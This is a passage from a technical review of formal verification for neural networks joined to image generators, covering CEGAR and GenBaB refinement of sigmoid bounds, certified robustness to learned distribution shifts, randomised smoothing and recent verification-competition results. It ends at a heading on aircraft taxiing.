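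The gains were larger on harder problems. One task was to prove a stability property for the controller of a simulated drone with six state variables. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN ran out of time after three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22, after 1.1 billion subproblems. Halving the range of each of the six inputs five times would produce about as many boxes, so verifying a network can take a lot of computation even when it has few inputs.

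### A "latent space" without a generator

Koller and colleagues shrink boxes in a similar way, but with zonotopes. The "latent space" in their paper is the cube of noise symbols from which a zonotope is built, and it exists for any network, with or without a generative model. Some of the symbols describe the input, and the others represent relaxation errors. For a composed network, the input symbols would be the generator's latent coordinates, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

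Because the input and output zonotopes share the input symbols, a condition on the output implies a condition on the input. In the one-latent example, the output zonotope was m = 0.33125 + 0.375e₁ + 0.09375e₂, where e₁ is z and e₂ is the relaxation error. An error requires m ≤ 0. Setting e₂ to −1, the value that makes an error easiest, gives 0.375e₁ ≤ −0.2375, so z must be below about −0.63. On the remaining range the ReLU is off, and the next pass proves the property. The method repeats this refinement several times after each split.

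On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, the refinement lowered the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652. The longest run fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds, but the average time rose slightly, from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds. On two benchmarks with even fewer inputs, the average time roughly doubled:

- With four inputs, the number of subproblems fell from 38 to 32, and the time rose from 0.4 to 0.7 seconds.
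- With two inputs, the number fell from 118 to 111, and the time rose from 18.7 to 36.1 seconds.

The refinement sped up verification on all five other benchmarks. On the sentence classifiers, it cut the average time from 1.6 to 0.3 seconds and raised the share of solved problems from 81% to 89%. Koller and colleagues explain that plain input splitting was already fast on ACAS Xu and the four-input benchmark.

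These results may underestimate how much refinement and clipping could help with a generator that has few latent coordinates. An ACAS Xu network has only 300 ReLUs, so bounding one more box takes very little time. In a composed network, each box requires a pass through a decoder and a classifier, so avoiding a box saves more time.

The networks in the clipping table and the drone controller do not contain image generators. The four-input benchmark might, but Koller and colleagues say only that it comes from an autonomous aircraft taxiing system. The clearest evidence from generators involves very few input dimensions. Mirman and colleagues split one-dimensional latent segments, and Katz and colleagues used small cells on their four-input network.

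## What can a verifier do when its first bounds on the sigmoids fail?

Splitting the latent box tightens the bounds on every pixel, including those whose bounds were already tight enough. A verifier can also leave the box whole and improve only the sigmoid bounds that made the proof fail. Many early tools could not do this. They enclosed each sigmoid between two lines once and stopped, even if the result was inconclusive. Wu and colleagues point out that α,β-CROWN never used its full five minutes on any of the sigmoid tasks in the 2021 verification competition, which suggests that it could make no further progress.

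Wu and colleagues use counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which adds a bound that rules out a spurious counterexample. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, which splits the input range of one sigmoid at a time and computes new linear bounds on each part.

### Abstract, prove, refine

The CEGAR method treats the composed network as a list of constraints, with one equation for each affine layer, each ReLU and each sigmoid. It then works in three steps:

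1. **Abstract.** The verifier keeps the affine layers and ReLUs exactly as they are, and replaces each sigmoid equation with the two starting lines from DeepPoly or CROWN.
2. **Prove.** A solver looks for values of all the variables, from the latent coordinates to the class scores, that satisfy every constraint and still let a rival class win. If no such assignment exists, the property holds.
3. **Refine.** If the solver finds one, the verifier applies the true sigmoid to each pixel's input and compares the result with the pixel's assigned value. If they all match, the counterexample is real. Otherwise the verifier adds bounds that exclude it and goes back to the second step.

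In the earlier example, the two pixels are x₁ = σ(z) and x₂ = σ(−z), with z between −2 and 2, and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.8. The true margin is always 0.2. At z = 0, DeepPoly's lines allow each pixel any brightness from 0.329 to 0.671, so the solver may return z = 0 with both pixels at 0.35, which gives a margin of −0.1. This counterexample is spurious because both pixels equal σ(0) = 0.5 when z = 0.

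The published algorithm tests whether the two values are equal, which is too strict in practice. For any nonzero fraction a, σ(a) is irrational, so an assignment written in finite decimals almost never matches the sigmoid exactly. An implementation can accept a small difference and then confirm the counterexample by running the composed network on its latent vector. Spurious assignments are worth running too, because the classifier may still be wrong on the image the generator actually produces.

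### A bound with a bend in it

Suppose the solver assigns a sigmoid f the input p and the output q, and q is below the true value f(p). The verifier needs a new lower bound that passes above the point (p, q) but never above the curve. Wu and colleagues use two straight pieces that meet on the curve at p:

h(x) = f(p) + β(x − p) for x ≤ p

h(x) = f(p) + γ(x − p) for x > p

They then require the sigmoid's output to be at least h(x). At p this bound equals f(p), so it excludes the false point whatever the slopes are. The slopes determine whether the bound is sound and how much else it excludes. A smaller slope to the left of p or a larger slope to the right makes the bound tighter.

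To exclude the point (0, 0.35), the verifier can split the lower bound at 0. The sigmoid is convex to the left of 0, so its tangent at 0, 0.5 + 0.25x, stays below it there. To the right the sigmoid is concave, so the chord from (0, 0.5) to (2, 0.881), which is about 0.5 + 0.190x, stays below it between those points. Both lines equal 0.5 at x = 0, so the new bound excludes an output of 0.35 there.

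The verifier also keeps the old line, which is still higher than the new one for inputs below about −1.18. At each input, the higher of the two lines is at most 0.041 below the curve, compared with 0.342 for the old line alone. If the verifier refines both pixels this way, x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.930 and the margin is at least 0.13, so the second call to the solver proves the property. If it refined only x₁, the abstraction would still allow a margin of −0.142 at other values of z, and the solver would return another spurious counterexample.

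The bend lets the bound exclude points that no straight line can. For example, it excludes the point (0, 0.48), which lies below the curve but inside its convex hull, so any straight line passing above that point would also cut off part of the curve. But the region above the bent bound is no longer convex, so the solver has to handle inputs below and above p as separate cases.

### Choosing the two slopes

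The right slopes depend on where p lies relative to the inflection point η. Let s be the smaller of f′(l) and f′(u), where l and u are the limits of the input range. This is the slope of DeepPoly's lines, and the curve is at least this steep throughout the range. For a false point below the curve, Wu and colleagues distinguish five cases:

- **The range crosses η and p is to its left.** The left piece is the tangent at p, which stays below the convex part of the curve. The right piece has slope s. It starts on the curve and never rises faster than the curve does, so it cannot overtake it.
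- **The range crosses η and p is exactly at η.** The left piece is the tangent and the right piece is the chord from p to u, as in the example.
- **The range crosses η and p is to its right.** The right piece is again the chord from p to u. The left piece runs from the point on the curve at p down to DeepPoly's lower line at η, and continues in the same direction. Between η and p it stays below a chord of the concave part. To the left of η it stays below DeepPoly's line, because it is at least as steep.
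- **The whole range is to the right of η.** The curve is concave, so both pieces are chords, one from l to p and one from p to u.
- **The whole range is to the left of η.** The curve is convex, so the tangent at p works on both sides and the bound has no bend.

If the false point is above the curve, the same rules apply in mirror image and give an upper bound.

In the third case, the formula for the left slope is

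β = (f(p) − f(l) − s(η − l)) / (p − η).

The published table mistakenly has f′(l) here instead of s, which the published proof uses. The two differ whenever the curve is flatter at u than at l. For a sigmoid with inputs between −0.5 and 6 and p = 5, the printed formula gives a slope of 0.100. At an input of −0.5, the line is then at 0.445, above the sigmoid's value of 0.378. A bound like that removes real images from the search, so the verifier could certify a classifier that gets them wrong. With s, the slope is 0.123 and the line is at 0.317 for the same input, which is below the curve. The first case of the mirrored table has the same error.

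Wu and colleagues say their slopes are the tightest possible for a given p, except the right slope in the first case and the left slope in the third, where a numerical search could do better. The difference can be large. On the range from −2 to 2 with p = 1, the formula gives a left slope of 0.402, so the line is at 0.329 when the input is 0, which is no better than DeepPoly's. A search would find a slope of 0.236 and put the line at 0.495, just under the true value of 0.5.

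### How many bounds to add at once

A spurious counterexample usually has wrong values at many pixels. One new bound is enough to exclude it, but the solver may then return almost the same assignment with the error moved to another pixel. Correcting every wrong pixel at once would take fewer rounds, but each bent bound can double the number of cases. Thirty bent bounds allow up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) combinations, although a good solver rules out most of them without checking each one.

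Wu and colleagues compromise by adding at most m bounds in the first round and multiplying this limit by k in each later round. They chose m = 30 and k = 2, which worked best in their tests, so the limits are 30, 60, 120 and so on. The verifier could first correct all 784 pixels of a digit in a single round in round six, and all 3,072 values of a colour photograph in round eight.

The paper's pseudocode goes through the sigmoids in order until it reaches the limit, rather than picking the pixels with the largest errors or those that affect the margin most. Choosing more carefully might save whole rounds, because a black corner of the image could otherwise use up bounds needed for the digit.

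### What the method guarantees

Wu and colleagues prove that the method is sound. They also prove that each refined abstraction still allows everything the real network can do and excludes the spurious counterexample that prompted it. Both results depend on sound slopes, so the third case must use s.

The theorems don't guarantee that the loop ends, and removing one point per round is not enough to ensure it. Suppose a sigmoid has inputs between −2 and 2, and the solver first returns a false point at p = 1. With the formula's slopes, the refined abstraction still allows an output of 0.530 at an input of 0.5, where the sigmoid is 0.622. If the solver returns that point next, the new bound still allows 0.476 at an input of 0.25, where the sigmoid is 0.562. The solver could keep returning false points at half the previous input forever, and the error would never fall below 0.085. Slopes found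 by search would stop this sequence, and a real solver may never produce it, but the theorems don't rule it out.

Even when the loop ends, it may take far too long, because each solver call searches over ReLU states and the cases created by earlier bounds.

### Writing the bounds as a network

Many fast verifiers accept only networks, not arbitrary bent constraints. Wu and colleagues therefore show how to express h with a leaky ReLU. If r is a leaky ReLU whose slope for negative inputs is α = β/γ, then

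h(x) = γ · r(x − p) + f(p).

In the example, α is 0.25/0.190, or about 1.31, so the leaky ReLU is steeper on the negative side. In an ordinary network it is flatter there, and a verifier would need relaxation lines that work for α above 1.

The encoding requires a pixel to be at least h(x) by setting it equal to h(x) + e, where e is a new non-negative input to the network. For an upper bound, e is non-positive. This turns the abstraction into an ordinary piecewise-linear network that standard deep-learning software can run. The published layer-by-layer equations leave out the factor γ, which an implementation has to restore.

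Wu and colleagues suggest this for future work and did not use it in their experiments. It also has a disadvantage for generators because every bound adds an input. A network that started with eight latent coordinates could soon have hundreds of inputs, which would make splitting the input box much less useful.

### Cutting the sigmoid's input range

GenBaB uses branch and bound instead of adding bent constraints. Unlike a ReLU, a sigmoid stays curved after any cut, so the verifier has to choose where to cut and may need to cut the same pixel again. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the algorithm works as follows:

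1. Run ordinary bound propagation on the whole network. If this proves the property, stop. Otherwise store the range of each neuron that feeds a nonlinear function, along with linear bounds on that neuron in terms of the network's input.
2. Take an unsolved subproblem, and choose a neuron with range l to u and a cutting point p inside that range.
3. Create two subproblems, one with the range l to p and one with p to u. Draw new lines for the functions that this neuron feeds, and impose the new limit through a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for ReLUs.
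4. Bound the margin in each subproblem and keep the unproved ones for further cuts, as in input splitting.

To save time, GenBaB does not recompute the ranges of the other neurons after a cut.

The two-pixel example shows the effect if we make it harder and let the margin be x₁ + x₂ − 0.95. Its true value is always 0.05, but the best single lines prove only that it is at least −0.005. Suppose the verifier cuts the input of x₁ at 0:

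- Where the input of x₁ is positive, the chord gives x₁ ≥ 0.5 + 0.190z. Tuning the line for x₂ to the opposite slope gives x₂ ≥ 0.459 − 0.190z. The sum is at least 0.959, so the margin is at least 0.009.
- Where it is negative, the bound stays at −0.005. The verifier then cuts the input of x₂ at 0. The margin is at least 0.009 on one side, and on the other, tangents at 0 give 0.05.

The proof takes two cuts and ends with three subproblems. A single cut of z at 0 would have been enough, because it narrows the ranges of both pixels together. This could matter a lot in a generator, where thousands of pixels depend on a few latent coordinates. Cutting a pixel's range is more attractive when there are many latent coordinates but only a few pixels cause the failure.

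### Choosing which neuron to cut, and where

Computing a full bound for every possible cut would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it. For a neuron with input a, it first works out how the new lines would change the bound near that neuron, which gives an expression of the form m ≥ A·a + c. It then replaces a with the linear bounds stored in the first step and takes the minimum over the input box, skipping the layers between the neuron and the network's input. The older ReLU rule of Bunel and colleagues uses a cruder estimate that ignores the linear term.

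Cutting the input range at its midpoint, the obvious choice, can work badly. For a sigmoid with inputs between −2 and 10, the midpoint is 4, where the curve is already nearly flat, so the left part still contains the whole bend. GenBaB therefore prepares a table in advance. For each pair of input limits on a fine grid, it finds the cutting point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides. Preparing the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid classifier and 55 seconds for a tanh one, and the verifier can reuse it for every image.

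Shi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 image classifiers, with a pixel ball of radius 1/255 and a five-minute limit. They kept only cases that plain CROWN could not prove and an attack could not refute. On four sigmoid networks, tuned lines without branching proved 126 of 400 cases, and GenBaB proved 196. On two tanh networks, the number rose from 31 to 59 of 200.

For sigmoids, the choice of neuron mattered much more than the choice of cutting point. With the generalised older rule and cuts at the midpoint, branching proved 138 of the 400 sigmoid cases. Choosing neurons with the new estimate raised this to 193, and taking cutting points from the table added only three more. The table helped more with GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, where it raised the number proved on the smallest network from 74 to 82 of 100.

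Branching does not always help when the first bounds are loose. On two classifiers of handwritten digits, one sigmoid and one tanh, GenBaB proved no more cases than tuned lines alone. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the initial bounds, which were typically too loose on the unsolved cases. A deep decoder could cause the same problem by making the pixel ranges very wide before the first sigmoid.

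Most generators mix ReLUs with curved functions. The closest evidence on such networks comes from four small vision transformers, which are image classifiers that combine ReLUs with products, quotients and exponentials. Without branching, α,β-CROWN proved 22 cases across the four. Branching only on ReLUs raised this to 235, and GenBaB reached 242, so nearly all the benefit in these networks came from branching on ReLUs. This may differ in a composed network, where most nonlinear neurons can be pixel sigmoids, and none of the experiments included an image generator.

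### CEGAR and GenBaB compared

CEGAR adds constraints to one problem, while GenBaB replaces a problem with two narrower ones. A bent bound tightens only one side of the curve. In the first example, the refined pixels could still be as bright as 0.671 at an input of 0, and only an upper bound would exclude that. A GenBaB cut allows tighter lines on both sides. But a bent bound applies to the whole latent box, whereas GenBaB may have to cut the same pixel again in many subproblems.

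The two methods also need different software. CEGAR requires a solver that handles piecewise-linear constraints and returns a full assignment when it finds a counterexample. Wu and colleagues used Marabou on CPUs with eight threads. GenBaB needs only bound propagation, so it can process large batches of subproblems on a GPU.

The two methods also choose what to refine differently. CEGAR corrects pixels that are wrong in one assignment, without estimating how much this will improve the margin. GenBaB chooses by estimating that improvement and does not use a spurious counterexample. An earlier verifier, VeriNet, partly combines these approaches. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (2020), use gradient descent to look for real counterexamples near spurious ones, and split the neurons with the greatest effect on the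 output. They describe the method as complete for ReLU networks but only sound for sigmoid and tanh.

Shi and colleagues provide the only direct comparison of CEGAR and GenBaB. It covers four sigmoid classifiers of handwritten digits, with a ball in pixel space around each of 100 images. The last column counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier should certify more than that.

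| Classifier | CEGAR | α,β-CROWN without branching | GenBaB | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 100 | 65 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| 6 layers of 200 | 75 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| 9 layers of 100 | 96 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Convolutional | 63 | 84 | 92 | 97 |

GenBaB certified more images than CEGAR on three of the four networks. Branching explains only part of this lead, because α,β-CROWN beat CEGAR on two of those networks without branching. The CEGAR figures come from Wu and colleagues' paper, where CEGAR started from PRIMA's joint relaxation and had 30 minutes per image on 16 processor threads. Different hardware and starting bounds may account for much of the gap.

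The result for the nine-layer network is the most worrying. CEGAR certified 96 of the 100 images, but an attack found counterexamples for eight, so at least four of the certificates must be wrong if both groups tested the same network and images. Shi and colleagues mark the figure as doubtful but do not identify the cause. The misprinted slope could produce such an error if it is also in the software, as could rounding or a mismatch between the two test setups. Until the cause is known, the soundness theorem supports the method more strongly than it supports this implementation.

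GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues list it among the components of the version that won the 2026 competition, which ran on a machine with a GPU. Marabou did not take part. Other recent work on branch and bound mostly stays with ReLUs. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses ReLU activations, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* and *Closing the Loop* define their neuron splits for ReLUs. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes case splitting as typical of piecewise-linear neurons, though it notes successful uses with other activations. No direct successor to the CEGAR method from 2025 or 2026 has been found, nor has any test of CEGAR and GenBaB on the same image generator.

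## How large a learned distribution shift has been certified?

Wu and colleagues (2022) provide the most detailed evidence. They certified small classifiers of handwritten digits against a learned shear up to an average δ of 0.157, and small classifiers of colour photographs against learned fog up to an average δ of 0.287. δ is the half-width of the latent box, in standard deviations of the prior network's distribution. Other studies have covered larger latent regions, but with a much smaller generator or a weaker kind of guarantee.

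### Small networks and a stepwise search

Wu and colleagues trained a separate conditional VAE with eight latent coordinates for each shift. The digit classifiers have two hidden layers with 64 to 192 neurons in total. The photograph classifiers have only about 2,300 and 4,100 parameters, calculated from the published layer sizes and assuming their convolutions use no padding.

To find the largest certifiable δ for an image, Wu and colleagues raised δ from zero in steps of 0.02 until the verifier failed. Each attempt could take up to 20 minutes on eight processor threads. They repeated this for the first 100 test images that the classifier labelled correctly, using six generator-classifier pairs for shear on MNIST digits and four for fog on CIFAR-10 photographs.

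They compared three verifiers. The first used only CROWN and DeepPoly bounds, with no search. The second used the solver Marabou, which kept the same two lines around each sigmoid but handled the ReLUs exactly by splitting on their states. The third added CEGAR, which refines the sigmoid bounds that a spurious counterexample violates. The table gives the mean largest δ for the first pair on each dataset, with the average time to prove it:

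| Shift | Bounds alone | Branch and bound | CEGAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shear, MNIST | 0.104 | 0.139 (7.8 s) | 0.157 (84.1 s) |
| Fog, CIFAR-10 | 0.219 | 0.273 (33.5 s) | 0.287 (140.8 s) |

CEGAR had the highest mean on all ten pairs, but ordinary branch and bound accounted for 65% to 86% of the total gain on each pair, including 66% on the first MNIST pair and 79% on the first CIFAR-10 pair. The gain from branch and bound came from splitting ReLUs, without changing the sigmoid bounds.

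CEGAR's first solver call is on the same problem as plain branch and bound, so the remaining gain comes from refinement. That gain averaged between 0.006 and 0.018, less than one step of the search. The running times are harder to compare because each verifier was timed at its own largest δ, and CEGAR was usually proving a harder property.

The verifier needed little refinement. On the digit networks, it averaged 0.6 to 1.5 rounds at the largest δ it proved. Two rounds add at most 90 new bounds, although each digit has 784 sigmoids. On the fog networks, it averaged 1.6 to 4.5 rounds, with large differences between images.

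### How much of the shift does the box contain?

A box of half-width 0.157 is small compared with the distribution it comes from. A normally distributed coordinate lies within 0.157 standard deviations of its mean about 12% of the time, and all eight do so together about six times in 100 million. Even at δ = 0.5, the box contains only about one random draw in 2,200.

These figures probably understate how many images the certificate covers. Shear has a single parameter, so only one or two of the eight latent coordinates may affect the decoder's output. If only one affects it, a box with δ = 0.157 covers 12% of the generator's random outputs. Wu and colleagues do not report how many coordinates affect the image, or what share of real sheared digits have encodings inside the box.

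The range of shear certified also depends on the centre of the box. The training digits had a random shear factor between 0.2 and 1.0, so none of them was upright. The prior network takes only the original digit as input, so its output cannot depend on how far that digit will be sheared. The box is therefore probably centred on a moderately sheared version of the digit, and the certificate covers slightly more and slightly less shear than that. It does not cover the whole range from upright to strongly slanted.

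The certified δ also depends on the generator. With the smallest digit classifier, the mean certified δ was 0.157 for the generator with 200 hidden neurons and 0.118 for the one with 400. This may be because the larger generator has looser bounds or because it changes the image more for the same δ, but the published figures don't show which. Changing the classifier while keeping the 200-neuron generator made much less difference, with means of 0.157, 0.150 and 0.146 for the three classifiers.

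### Which shifts were easiest to certify?

Wu and colleagues then fixed δ at three values and tested ten shifts. They used one pair of architectures for digits and one for photographs, again with 100 correctly classified images and a 20-minute limit. The table gives the number of images they certified:

| Dataset and shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
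| MNIST contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

At δ = 0.5, certification fails for almost all images under the three digit shifts that move pen strokes (scale, shear and rotation), but succeeds for most images under changes in brightness, contrast and blur. This may be because moving a stroke makes the set of images curve sharply, while a change in brightness is closer to linear, so linear bounds should approximate it better.

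However, each shift has its own generator, so the same δ can produce a barely visible blur but an obvious rotation. The table therefore doesn't prove that these classifiers resist blur better than rotation when the two are equally visible. Comparisons along a row are safer, because the generator and classifier stay the same and only the box grows. For example, certification against shear drops sharply between 0.1 and 0.2.

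An image without a certificate may have a real counterexample, or the verifier may have run out of time. Wu and colleagues count only the certified images, so readers can't separate the two cases from the table. For shear at δ = 0.5, the verifier certified nothing and took 135.6 seconds on average. If that average covers all 100 images, at most 11 can have used the full 20-minute limit, and most of the others probably had real counterexamples. If it excludes timeouts, the number of timeouts is unknown.

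A large enough shift must make real errors common. When Wu and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained digit classifier on images from the shear generator, its accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 97.9% on the original digits. No verifier, however precise, could certify such a classifier over most of the learned shift.

### Does training help?

Wu and colleagues compared four ways to train the digit classifier against shear:

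- Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training on the original digits.
- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that predict the label equally well in several training environments.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) training uses the worst pixel noise that a gradient attack can find, here with a radius of 0.3.
- Model-based dataset augmentation (MDA) uses images from a learned model of the shift.

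The experiments used the first 500 correctly classified images for each classifier and verified "targeted" robustness, which usually means ruling out one chosen wrong class rather than all of them.

| Training | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on generated digits | Certified at δ = 0.05 | Certified at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| IRM | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
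| PGD | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| MDA | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

MDA did best on the generated digits and on both certification tests, and its accuracy on the original digits was only 0.7 points below ERM's. Knowing the shift in advance clearly helped. But if the generator that supplied MDA's training images also defined the property, some of MDA's lead may come from fitting that generator's artifacts, and the classifier might do less well on real sheared digits.

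IRM and PGD have almost the same accuracy on generated digits, but at δ = 0.1 the verifier certified half as many images for IRM as for PGD. Wu and colleagues conclude that the IRM classifier is much less robust and that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. That may be true, but a lower certified rate can also mean that a network is harder to verify. Without the number of counterexamples, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from actual errors.

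The ERM row is also hard to reconcile with the earlier shear test, where 76 of 100 images were certified at δ = 0.1 with the same pair of architectures. The rate here is only 62.4%, even though ruling out one wrong class should be easier than ruling out nine. The choice of images alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The two tests may have used separately trained networks or different time limits. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing the four training methods than for estimating how robust such classifiers are.

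### Is lazy refinement worth the trouble?

CEGAR's lazy refinement did better than giving every sigmoid two-segment bounds from the start. For the first digit pair, CEGAR certified an average δ of 0.157, compared with 0.137 for the eager version.

On five of the six digit pairs, the eager version did worse than even branch and bound with single straight lines. This is the clearest evidence for refining selectively.

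The evidence is weaker for the chosen refinement schedule, which has a first-round limit of m = 30 new bounds and a growth factor of k = 2. Wu and colleagues tested six combinations of m and k on ten digit images and ten photographs, and only this one solved all 20 tasks. But they set each image's δ to the largest value they had already proved. If those values came from the main experiment, which used m = 30 and k = 2, this combination had an advantage because it had already solved every task. On the photographs, m = 50 with k = 2 also solved all ten tasks and was faster, averaging 82.2 seconds instead of 100.7.

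The four sigmoid classifiers from the comparison with GenBaB show what CEGAR adds without a generator. Refinement raised the number of images certified above what PRIMA's joint bounds achieved alone:

| Classifier | PRIMA alone | PRIMA and CEGAR |
|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 100 | 52 | 65 |
| 6 layers of 200 | 65 | 75 |
| 9 layers of 100 | 57 | 96 |
| Convolutional | 56 | 63 |

Refinement produced its biggest gain, from 57 to 96, on the nine-layer network where Shi and colleagues' attack contradicts at least four of the certificates. It raised the total for the other three networks from 173 to 203.

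The gain was smaller still on the 35 sigmoid tasks from the 2021 verification competition, where PRIMA with CEGAR proved one task beyond the 29 that α,β-CROWN had proved. VeriNet, another competitor, proved 20.

The doubt about the nine-layer network also affects the generator results. If the cause is an unsound slope in the refinement code, some of the δ values for CEGAR could be too high. The values for bounds alone and for branch and bound don't depend on that code, so the more cautious figures for the first two pairs are 0.139 for shear and 0.273 for fog, not much lower than the CEGAR values.

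### A larger box with a smaller generator

In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (2021), Toledo, Shriver and colleagues had already verified a classifier over a much larger latent box. To stop verifiers from reporting counterexamples that look like random noise, they placed a VAE decoder in front of a classifier of clothing images. The VAE is not conditional, so its latent vector describes a whole garment rather than a change to a given photograph, and there is no known correct label to check.

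One study checked 20 rules about the classifier's scores. One rule requires that whenever the classifier labels an image as a sneaker, it ranks "sandal" above "shirt". The checks covered two-dimensional latent vectors with each coordinate between −3 and 3, a box that contains about 99.5% of the VAE's prior distribution.

The decoder had to be very simple for this to work. It had one hidden layer of 24 neurons, and ReLUs approximated its output sigmoids. The approximation rises linearly from 0 at −2 to 1 at 2, so it differs from the true sigmoid by up to 0.119, or about 30 grey levels.

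Toledo and colleagues gave three verifiers an hour per run on one processor core. One of them, nnenum, proved 25 problems with the decoder in place. There were only 20 rules, and each tool ran five times on each, so the 25 must include repeated proofs of the same rule. The count would correspond to five rules if nnenum proved each of them in all five runs. No verifier proved any rule over all possible pixel values, which is unsurprising because most of those inputs are noise.

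The decoder also made the counterexamples more realistic. Toledo and colleagues measured how closely a larger VAE could reconstruct each one, with a score of 1 for a perfect match. The median score rose from below 0.1 to above 0.6, and many of the images looked like boots, trousers or sandals. Verifiers did not scale to larger decoders or to a drone controller with more than 475,000 neurons, so they only searched for counterexamples in those experiments and did not produce any proofs.

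### Larger classifiers with a weaker guarantee

Wong and Kolter used randomised smoothing to certify a far larger classifier, a 28-layer residual network. They added Gaussian noise to the latent vector before decoding. The certificate applies to the vote over many noisy copies, not to a single run of the classifier.

If the true probability of the winning class is at least ℓ, and ℓ is above one half, the vote cannot change for any latent shift of Euclidean length less than

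r = σΦ⁻¹(ℓ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Nobody knows the true probability, so Wong and Kolter estimated a lower limit for it from 10,000 samples. Each image has a 0.1% chance of receiving a false certificate because its samples were unrepresentative. A sound deterministic verifier has no such chance of error.

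Even if all 10,000 samples agree, the lower limit is only 0.9993, so r can't exceed about 3.2σ. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. For common corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs, Wong and Kolter chose three noise levels that could just reach the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the encodings of real corrupted images:

| Noise σ | Accuracy on clean images | Certified at radius 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
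|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

The certified accuracy of 86.7% at radius 2.7 equals the accuracy on clean images and may be a misprint. That accuracy would require every correctly classified image to receive about 81% of the votes. The 39.4% certified at the median radius looks more plausible. Wong and Kolter report that this radius includes most examples of defocus blur and JPEG compression.

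They certified nothing at radius 10.2. The learned set has a radius of 28, and they suspect that the noise pushes the samples, whose typical length they give as about 23, too close to its edge. But their architecture table gives the decoder's input size as 500, and with 500 latent coordinates, noise with σ = 3.19 has a typical length of about 71. The decoder may therefore mostly be producing images from latent vectors it rarely saw in training.

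Wong and Kolter also certified a network against changes in lighting, using a task where it labels the material at each pixel of an indoor scene. At the median radius of 7.35, its labels were certifiably correct for 12.4% of pixels. The task was difficult even without a guarantee, because the network's ordinary accuracy under changed lighting was 30.7%.

Smoothing can handle large networks because it only runs them, while a deterministic verifier must bound every nonlinear neuron. But no published experiment compares the two methods on the same generator, and a radius of 3.9 in Wong and Kolter's 500-dimensional ball can't be compared with a half-width of 0.287 in Wu and colleagues' eight-dimensional box.

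### Has the scale grown since 2022?

Verifiers now handle much larger classifiers, at least for pixel noise. Wu and colleagues said their method could not handle residual networks. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues included two residual networks, with 17 and 19 convolutional layers, that sort small colour photographs into 100 classes. α,β-CROWN resolved 160 of 200 tasks on these networks within 100 seconds each, proving 127 and finding counterexamples for 33. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images that plain CROWN could verify.

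Robey, one of Wu's co-authors, reprints the 2022 study as a chapter of the dissertation *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), with the same comparison of verifiers and the same test of different shifts. No later study appears to measure the largest certifiable δ for learned shifts on bigger generators.

Recent work has mostly moved to related problems. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) verified a joined encoder, decoder and task network. It proved robustness for 44% of 600 properties, and networks with 16 latent dimensions did better than those with 64. The properties describe noise that an attacker adds to a radio signal, not a natural change in an image. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) takes a probabilistic approach, applying randomised smoothing in a generator's latent space to ordinary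 classifiers and to classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts.

The shear networks became a standard test. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a benchmark from the Marabou team that joins a shear generator to a digit classifier. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that α,β-CROWN often proved these tasks in 1 to 5 seconds. Marabou, the solver used in the original experiments, typically took 8 to 100 seconds and left some unsolved.

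The benchmark's description does not give δ, so these times show that verifiers have become faster on such networks, but not that they can certify a larger shift. The competition was still using the benchmark in 2026, with 28 × 28-pixel digits and shear as the only shift.

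## What happens when the joined network controls an aircraft or a car?

A controller turns each camera image into an action, such as a steering angle or a braking force. If it replaces the classifier, the composed network outputs an action instead of class scores. The input then includes the vehicle's state, such as its position and heading, because the state largely determines what the camera records.

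When the network controls a vehicle, a single output no longer has a margin that shows whether it is right. Steering slightly left is harmless in the middle of a runway but dangerous at its left edge, and a small error may matter only if it recurs for several seconds. The property to prove is therefore that the vehicle's whole path never enters an unsafe state. To prove this, a verifier computes the reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle could be in after one step, and uses that set as the input for the next step. Any overestimate in one step carries into the next, so bounds that are tight enough for one decision may be useless after a hundred.

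### Taxiing down a runway

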